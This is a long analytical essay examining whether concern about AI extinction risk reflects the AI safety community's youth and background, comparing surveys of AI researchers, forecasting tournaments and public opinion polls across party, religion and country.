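Fellows also depend on their mentors. The employers MATS Research interviewed gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a trusted colleague's endorsement, than to credentials, interviews or publications. So a fellow who tells a mentor that the danger is exaggerated may worry about losing a reference. When fellows apply to stay for another six to twelve months, MATS reduces this pressure by having reviewers judge their work without knowing who wrote it, but the mentor's endorsement still counts. No one has measured how often fellows hide their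 doubts.

### How youth could help

Young researchers may know current AI systems better, and they have no older theory to defend. The evidence that they know current systems better is mixed. MATS Research heard that senior engineers use AI coding tools much more effectively than juniors because they notice when the code is badly designed. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, safety researchers were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts than other experts were, most clearly with difficult concepts such as Markov random fields, a way of modelling variables that influence each other. That technique is much older than today's language models, so familiarity with it may reflect how long ago people trained more than how well they understand current systems.

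The second advantage has some support from the history of science. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined areas of the life sciences in which an eminent researcher had died prematurely. After the death, the researcher's collaborators published less in the area, while scientists from outside it published more, and the newcomers' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Established figures can apparently keep good ideas out, even without meaning to. But the newcomers were not necessarily young. The AI safety community now has eminent figures of its own, who could discourage outsiders in the same way.

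### How well do junior forecasters predict?

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, a group very like the AI safety community. Of these, 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Counting those with no experience, about 85% of the whole group had at most five years. Three-quarters of the participants gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

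| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real software problems solved | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks completed | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity challenges solved | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
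| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Only two of the forecasts were clearly too high, and the group underestimated revenue by almost half. This is not what we would expect if inexperienced, worried people tended to exaggerate the pace of AI. The group's two largest proportional errors were about customers and voters. That fits the suspicion that young technologists understand machines better than they understand society, although Epoch AI notes that forecasters also had worse data on those questions. The test had no comparison group of senior people, who might have made the same mistakes.

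Participants who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could be chance.

### Does seniority change researchers' forecasts?

In the largest relevant survey, run in 2023, the research group AI Impacts contacted everyone it could reach who had published the year before at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people replied. Neither respondents' time in the field nor their citation counts made a significant difference to when they expected AI to outperform people at every task. The survey team also checked other personal details, including the year people started their PhDs, and found that only sex and the region where people had studied stood out as linked to different views about AI's arrival or its effects on humanity. A survey of this size should have shown it if long experience made researchers much calmer about AI.

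Senior researchers, those with at least 1,000 citations, replied at 69% of the average rate, but this can't have distorted the results much. If 20% of the people invited were that senior, and they put the risk of catastrophe five percentage points lower than everyone else, they would have made up about 14% of the respondents, and their lower response rate would have raised the average estimate by only about 0.3 points. The survey is three years old, and the results of the 2024 edition had not appeared when AI Impacts' *FAQ* described its methods in October 2025.

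Severin Field's smaller survey seems to show the opposite. On average, safety researchers rated the claim that human-level AI is too far away to worry about at 1.9 out of 5, and academics rated it at 3.2. Safety researchers were also more inclined to think that existing methods could produce such AI, averaging 3.6 to the academics' 2.4. But most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship, while most of the other people Field contacted had published at a leading machine-learning conference. The two groups probably differed in career stage as well as subject, so either could explain the gap. Comparing doctoral students with professors within machine learning would help separate the two. Field wrote to about 100 doctoral students, but at the survey's overall response rate of 10%, only about ten would have answered.

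### Age, year of birth and year of joining

In the 2022 EA Survey, younger respondents gave more priority to longtermist causes, which is only indirect evidence about their views on AI. The 2017 survey found that the earliest members supported AI work most, and people who joined early are now older than most recruits. Three imaginary respondents to the 2024 survey show how both patterns can hold at once.

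| Respondent | Born | Got involved | Age in 2024 | Years involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1993 | 2014 | 31 | 10 |
| Ben | 1993 | 2023 | 31 | 1 |
| Carol | 1983 | 2014 | 41 | 10 |

If Ana cares more about AI than Ben does, age can't be the reason, but it might be that she has been involved longer or that she joined when a larger share of members came from LessWrong. If Ana cares more than Carol does, the reason could be that Ana is younger or that she grew up with different technology. A single survey can't separate these two explanations, because anyone's age in 2024 is 2024 minus their year of birth.

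Earlier surveys only partly solve the problem. Analysts could compare Ana with someone who was 31 in 2014, but AI changed a lot in between, and that could have affected both people's views. For now, the apparent effect of youth among effective altruists could equally be a generational effect.

Older Americans have tended to worry more than younger ones about AI in daily life. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 61% of those aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 42% of those under 30. If members of the AI safety community resembled other people their age, the community's youth would make it less worried.

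The effect of age may depend on the kind of worry, though. In a 2025 Pew survey, 61% of adults under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those 65 or over. Neither question was about extinction, and someone who worries about creative thinking may never have considered an AI takeover. Still, the two results show that neither the young nor the old are more worried about AI on every question.

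### Senior scientists on both sides

Members of the AI safety community often answer the charge of inexperience by naming Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the work behind modern neural networks. Hinton left Google in 2023, at 75, to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought AI would not surpass people for 30 to 50 years or more, but no longer thought so. Bengio, then 59, also said in 2023 that he had become much more worried, and he later moved much of his research into safety.

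Hinton and Bengio formed their views of AI long before the AI safety community existed, and Hinton in particular did not need a job or a grant in AI safety. Their concern disproves the claim that only young people with careers to make take the danger seriously. However, they shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who has similar experience but thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero.

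Neither side can settle the question by naming more senior researchers who agree with it. If 40% of junior researchers but only 20% of senior ones were worried about extinction, a group of 1,000 senior researchers would still include 200 who could sign an open letter and 800 whom critics could quote. Famous converts are also easier to remember than famous scientists whose views never changed. Hinton and Bengio may not have reached their views independently, since they have known each other's work for decades and changed their minds at about the same time, as language models improved. The AI Impacts survey is better evidence about seniority because its organisers did not choose respondents for their opinions.

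### Leaders want more experienced recruits

In memos for the 2026 summit on existential risk, guests broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talented people, not money. One guest wrote in the pre-summit survey that recruiting experienced people who could start and lead organisations was much more important than recruiting juniors, and described most fellowships as internship programmes for AI companies. MATS Research heard similar concerns from employers. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations turn down promising newcomers even when they have money to pay them. Only a few dozen people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and they are often quite junior, so inexperience may influence which ideas get funding as well as who works on them.

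*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* argues that capable juniors could learn the missing skills, which include running organisations and programmes. According to the post, the field gives them clear routes into research but few into other work, so people become researchers even when the job doesn't suit them. The post announces a residency meant to provide another route. Such training would make the community's members more experienced, but it wouldn't add anyone who had gained their knowledge of institutions elsewhere.

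Hiring mid-career people could add such knowledge. But employers who rely on endorsements from trusted colleagues will probably miss dissenting outsiders, such as a former safety inspector who thinks regulators could contain a dangerous AI system.

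## Do forecasters and AI researchers outside the community agree with it?

They agree in part. AI researchers typically put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similar at 5% or 10%, which is well below the 25% median among the AI safety community's leaders but far from negligible. Superforecasters have put the chance of extinction from AI this century at under 0.5%, and four months of discussion with experts who were more worried barely changed either group's views.

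### When is agreement evidence?

If people unlike the community's members share their fears, members' common traits become a less likely explanation for those fears. But such agreement counts only under three conditions:

- Both groups answered the same question, since similar words can hide different opinions.
- The outsiders reached their views by a separate route, and not by reading the community's arguments or estimates.
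- The outsiders could have disagreed, which is doubtful if the organisers invited only worried people.

Suppose independent outsiders would share the community's worry 60% of the time if it were well founded and 20% if it were not. Someone who started at even odds and learned that the outsiders were worried should become 75% confident that the worry is well founded. If the outsiders merely repeat what the community says, and so would share the worry 90% of the time in either case, their agreement should leave that person at 50%. Disagreement, too, is evidence only if it is more likely when the worry is unfounded, and it may not be if sceptics share the same mistakes.

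Every comparison group resembles the community in some way. AI researchers are also mostly male and technically trained, so comparing the community with them can't show whether those traits affect views about AI risk. That comparison is a better test of whether effective altruist and rationalist ideas influence those views. Superforecasters come from many occupations, so comparing the community with them is a better test of the effect of technical training.

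### What AI researchers think

In 2023, AI Impacts ran the largest survey so far of AI researchers' views on extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues worded the question in four ways, as they report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Nearly everyone answered the first version in the table, and most also answered one of the other three, chosen at random.

| What respondents estimated | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
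|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, if AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 5% | 38% |
| AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome within 100 years, whatever the reason | 5% | 41% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, and people tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%. The share answering at least 10% was 47% for AI in general and 51% for loss of control, and the median doubled because that share passed half. The wording therefore affected answers less than the difference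 in medians suggests.

Question wording mattered much more for dates. Some respondents named the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and their answers put it 17 years away. Answers from those who instead gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues accept that such effects make even the average answers an unreliable guide. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but weak evidence of how large the danger is.

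Before their 2026 summit, the community's leaders answered a question similar to the one with a 100-year limit, but theirs covered every cause of catastrophe. The leaders' median was five times the researchers' median. The averages are closer, at 34% for the leaders and 16.2% for the researchers who answered the second version, because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates.

The survey's organisers are part of the AI safety community, and Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support AI safety work, paid for it. Only 15% of the people contacted replied, so worried researchers might be over-represented. To limit this, the organisers offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Even if the people who didn't reply were half as likely as respondents to put the risk at 10%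 or more, the share across everyone contacted would be about 27%, compared with 47% among respondents.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports very different answers from people who chose to attend an event about AI risk at Harvard. When asked a version of the same question before the event began, they gave a median answer between 40% and 60%.

Two results suggest that many AI researchers did not get their estimates from the community. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of advanced AI still gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 9% for those who had thought about them a lot. The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in the 2016 survey, before ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023 made the subject prominent.

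Two tables in the paper contradict each other. In one, 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, which would imply a much bigger effect of prior thought. In the other, the same group's median is 5%, which is impossible if the 71% is correct.

Differences between regions also count against a purely cultural explanation. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. They also expected AI to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents. They were the largest regional group in the survey, while effective altruism and the rationalist community are mostly Western. If the culture of those movements were the main source of concern about AI, we would expect researchers educated in Asia to be less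 worried.

The researchers agreed less with the community about why AI is dangerous. Of eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043, they considered acting to gain power the least likely. When they rated eleven worrying scenarios, 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful system with the wrong goals ranked seventh. 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

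Yet the respondents did not reject the community's assumptions outright. The median respondent gave about a 50% chance that the argument that AI doing its own research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years is right. Some 54% said the danger of AI giving people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" was at least a very important problem. Most did not think working on that problem today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, but 70% wanted society to give safety research higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

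Other surveys of researchers found less concern. In a 2019 survey, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, 36% thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and the rest disagreed. Only about 5% of those invited to the 2022 survey took part.

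### Experts and superforecasters in a tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to forecast threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. From June to October they made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers could not pay participants for being right about 2100, so they rewarded persuasive explanations and accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast.

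The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The table gives the medians for extinction caused by AI, as Grace and colleagues report them.

| Group | Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 95% interval for the median |
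|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI experts' interval is so wide that it overlaps with the superforecasters'. These figures are also not directly comparable with those from the AI Impacts survey, because a future in which people survive but permanently lose control would count in most of that survey's questions but not as extinction in the tournament.

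The expert medians are a poor outside check on the community, because about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the extreme case, every expert who had attended would have given an estimate above the expert median. Of every 100 experts, 50 are above the median, so only eight of the 58 who had never attended could be above it. The median would then be higher than the estimates of about 86% of the experts who had never attended. The real effect is probably smaller, since going to a meetup doesn't make someone worried about AI.

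Experts also dropped out at a higher rate than superforecasters (51% against 19%). A reader of the announcement suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

The answers might also depend on whether people think in percentages or odds. In a separate experiment, college graduates gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. Their median was about 1 in 15 million when they first read examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". *A major flaw* (2025), a forum post about the institute's more recent work, points out that this is a 750,000-fold difference.

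AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own survey, since someone who meant a tiny probability would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. An institute staff member, speaking personally, expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected than the public, because experts usually have settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Both arguments are reasonable, but the experiment didn't include either group.

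### Why did so few people change their minds?

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though the organisers paid participants to share their best arguments. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that supports what they already think when they won't soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Participants who predicted other people's forecasts well tended to give lower estimates of every risk.

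The format may also have limited persuasion. One participant recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback on a forecast often took more than a week to arrive. Another thought written comments were unsuited to such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Successful group discussions, like those in Buenos Aires, have usually let people question each other directly.

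Experts and superforecasters disagreed less about what to do. When dividing an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters' choice is better evidence of the value of AI safety work, because they rated the danger much lower and many of the experts had links to effective altruism.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all of them experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most.

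The two sides still didn't converge. By their own forecasts, resolving one of the best cruxes would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the project as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

The sceptics and the worried participants were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics thought there was a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried participants put it at 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI might do terrible harm and whether that harm would amount to an existential catastrophe.

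### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
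| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts had considered each of the four results two to four times as likely as the superforecasters had. The results were not independent, because improvements in language models probably contributed to all of them. They are closer to one surprise than four, so they favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of perhaps three, rather than the roughly 65 that independent results would give.

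The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts were further off. The experts may simply expect most technologies to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

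The participants who were most accurate on short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risks, so neither side can use its short-term record as evidence that it is right about extinction.

The results do weaken one reason for the superforecasters' low estimates, their expectation that powerful AI would take a long time. When they were told to assume that developers would build artificial general intelligence or something equally transformative by 2070, their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI more than quadrupled, to about 1%. That is still only a third of the AI experts' 3%, which did not depend on the same assumption, so disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive can't explain the whole gap.

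### Newer panels

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions about AI to experts, superforecasters and the public in regular waves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a wave about whether AI could speed up its own development, one of the community's main concerns. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, in which panellists updated a forecast from the summer of 2025. The panel can therefore track changes in the same people's views, unlike AI Impacts, which invites a new set of authors to each survey.

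The panel's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. The middle half of their estimates ran from 30% to 81%, and the most doubtful tenth gave about 10%. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, and its AI agents had found it. The AI Impacts respondents had also been too cautious. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics.

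Outsiders' doubts about the speed of AI progress are therefore a poor reason for the community to lower its own estimates, though their doubts about extinction may still be sound.

The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts on its LEAP panel gave a 23% chance to a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030. The experts had instead predicted what share of panellists would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. Someone could be 90% sure that progress will be moderate, yet expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after readers complained, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

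### Background, base rates or familiarity?

The experts and superforecasters may have disagreed because they knew different arguments, had different backgrounds or reasoned differently about rare events.

Unfamiliarity with the arguments seems to explain little of the superforecasters' scepticism, since they heard the arguments for months without becoming much more worried. Among experts, however, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that those least familiar with safety concepts were the least worried, and the AI Impacts survey had similar results. Arguments did sometimes persuade superforecasters. One participant used existing research on causality to convince a doubter that getting AI to understand cause and effect might be a solvable problem. The same participant reported that many superforecasters suspected the recent progress in AI was hype, as it had been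 before.

Reasoning from base rates, or how often something has happened in the past, better explains the superforecasters' low estimate. Humans have survived for roughly 3,000 centuries, which suggests a natural extinction risk of about 0.03% per century. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI alone is more than ten times that, so they allowed a lot for new technology, but they started from a low number. Worried experts often start from a different comparison, such as what happened to other species when a more capable one appeared. Neither comparison is clearly correct, because nobody has built machines more capable than people.

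Assuming that nothing will change has a mixed record. In the tournament, a simple rule based on that assumption beat most individual forecasters, partly because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen. The same assumption would have led someone to underestimate AI.

The forecasts for nuclear war suggest that much of the gap between experts and superforecasters has nothing to do with AI. Experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55% and superforecasters put it at 0.074%, a ratio of about 7.4. The ratio between AI experts and superforecasters for extinction from AI was about 7.9. It should have been much larger if the community's arguments about AI were the main cause of the disagreement. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so specialists and generalists seem to approach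 extinction differently whatever the threat.

Many of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, so their background could still explain part of the gap for both dangers. The institute could test this with its existing data by publishing separate medians for AI experts who had and had not attended a meetup. If those who had not attended also gave about 3%, the movement would be an unlikely source of the experts' concern, but if they gave closer to 0.4%, the AI experts' median would mostly reflect the views of people connected to the movement.

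## Does the public share the concern across politics, religion and country?

Most Americans in both main parties are uneasy about AI and want people to stay in control of it. But they worry more about jobs and misuse than about extinction, and few treat AI as a leading political issue. By late 2026 Democrats were becoming more worried than Republicans. People in some other countries, such as South Korea, are much less concerned.

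### General unease and worry about jobs

Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, but reached 52% by August 2023. It has hardly moved since, and was 52% again in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 people, in which 9% were more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, 2026).

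Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) draws on the February survey of 5,119 adults in which women were warier than men. In that survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected it to be good.

Some results look more favourable to AI. In a July 2026 HarrisX poll of 2,011 registered voters, 56% had a favourable view of AI and 36% an unfavourable one, as Barrab (2026) reports in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*. In an NBC News poll a few months earlier, only 26% of voters viewed AI favourably and 46% viewed it negatively (The Washington Times, 2026). NBC News may have made it easier to give a neutral answer, since 28% of voters in its poll took neither side, compared with 8% in the HarrisX poll. That can't explain the whole difference, because negative views led by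 20 points in the NBC News poll and favourable views led by 20 points in the HarrisX poll.

Job loss is the most common specific worry. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025. Respondents chose the harms that concerned them from a list of 20 and rated how worried they were. Most (64%) were at least "somewhat worried" about job loss, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. The margin of error for the national figures is about 0.6 points, but "somewhat worried" is a low bar. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, and 5% expected an increase.

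### How many people expect extinction?

The share of Americans who seem to fear extinction from AI varies widely depending on the question asked. The table compares results from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), and YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

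| Answer | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% | YouGov, March 2026 |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain, May–June 2026 |
| AI is one of the three likeliest causes of human extinction | 16% | YouGov, August 2025 |
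| AI is one of my top two political issues | 6% | Jain, May–June 2026 |

Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still be somewhat concerned about it. Timing may also have affected Quinnipiac's results, since it published the poll soon after a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents.

News reports can exaggerate the results further. On 16 September 2026, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune published *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The two articles seem to describe the same poll, but the Express Tribune reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a "moderate risk", which is not quite the same as being afraid.

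When YouGov asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, AI came fifth, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). It was only slightly ahead of a religious apocalypse, at 12%. Toby Ord, by contrast, attributes more than half of the existential risk over the next century to AI.

Few voters who expect AI to cause extinction treat it as a top political issue. Jain reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely, and that 25% thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues. The remaining 2% or so, about one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, did rank AI that highly, compared with about one in eighteen of the other voters. Expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to voters' political priorities.

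About a quarter of the leaders surveyed before the 2026 summit on existential risk also put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or more. Their resemblance to the voters who called extinction likely is probably superficial, because the leaders had made careers of reducing the risk, while most of those voters may have given it little thought.

The public is also more worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Respondents to Anthropic's survey worried more often about crime, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Only three of the survey's 20 harms worried a majority of respondents, and every harm worried at least a quarter, so between 25% and 50% must have been worried about AI going rogue.

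Many people fear both misuse of AI and AI acting on its own. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The community's leaders also gave more priority to people seizing power with AI than to misaligned AI, though members of the public who worry about misuse are probably thinking more of criminals than of coups.

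### How much caution do people want?

Support for caution is high, but how high depends on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies, and it reported the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | Ban wins, 63% to 17% |
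| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | Standards win, 66% to 21% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | Standards win, 78% to 8% |

The share of voters who prefer a ban is 63% or 21%, depending on the question, and either figure alone leaves out the most popular option, which is regulation without a ban. Support for stopping new local data centres similarly fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules.

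The institute's highest figures come from statements that voters could simply agree with. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People tend to agree with survey statements, especially when agreeing seems to have no downside.

Questions that mention a trade-off are a better test. Quinnipiac found that 86% would support independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But only 27% of respondents to Anthropic's survey chose slowing development as one of the three best ways to make sure AI benefits humanity, fewer than chose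 making companies legally liable for harm (47%) or putting safety before growth (44%). The public seems willing to accept slower development in exchange for safety but does not often seek a slowdown for its own sake.

### Party, religion, education and race

Until recently, party made little difference to general worry. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI (*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, 2026). Republicans had been more concerned in earlier years. Among Anthropic's respondents, 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans worried about job loss. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), between 84% and 87% of Republicans, Democrats and independents saw at least some risk to society from AI.

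Democrats and liberals have since become more worried. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Views on the pace of AI seem to have diverged within months. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In a late September poll of 2,140 adults, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought its development was too fast, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Different pollsters ran the two surveys, so the gap may not have widened quite that much.

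The change probably has much to do with who is in power. President Trump opposes a slowdown, and in the September poll 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Pew found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a similar reversal in confidence that AI will act in the public interest. Partisanship can therefore affect views about AI, but it can't explain why a left-leaning AI safety community was worried years before most liberals were.

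The parties still agree on some policies. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. They disagree more about whether current policy is adequate. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,320 adults that summer, found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

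Few polls break down views on AI by religion. A Fox News (2026) poll in April found that 52% of Catholic voters had a favourable view of AI, almost the same as Republicans (53%). In the 2024 General Social Survey, 27% of Americans had no religion. Even if all of them were among the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival, 46% of adults would be both religious and concerned, which is 63% of religious people. General concern about survival is therefore not limited to secular Americans. The 27% of voters who think extinction is likely, however, could in principle all be secular.

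Clearer Thinking, which studies reasoning and psychology, found that demographic traits explained only 8% of the variation in concern about AI. Only spirituality and being a woman had noticeable effects, both small, and politics had no significant effect. Respondents were least concerned, out of 16 possible worries, about the suffering of AI systems, so the public doesn't seem to share the AI safety community's interest in digital minds.

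Anthropic's respondents with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to worry about job loss than those with a high school education or less, perhaps because AI can already do more of their work.

Feeling negative about AI and expecting it to end humanity are evidently different opinions. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 42% of white respondents felt negative about AI, compared with 34% of Hispanic and 25% of Black respondents. But similar shares named AI as a likely cause of extinction, at 16% of white, 20% of Hispanic and 17% of Black respondents. These differences are too small to be meaningful because only 145 Black and 178 Hispanic people took part.

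### Other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. In spring 2025 Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned, but only 16% of South Koreans were. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos polled people online, which over-represents educated city dwellers in China, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 44 points.

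These international surveys measured general attitudes toward AI, so they can't show how many people in each country expect extinction. Attitudes and expectations can differ. For example, AI researchers educated in Asia estimated the danger to be higher than their Western colleagues did, even though the public in several Asian countries is more optimistic about AI.

### Alliances between unlike groups

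Some statements and bills on AI have attracted people who agree about little else. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Besides Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the signatories included Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. The Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also signed.

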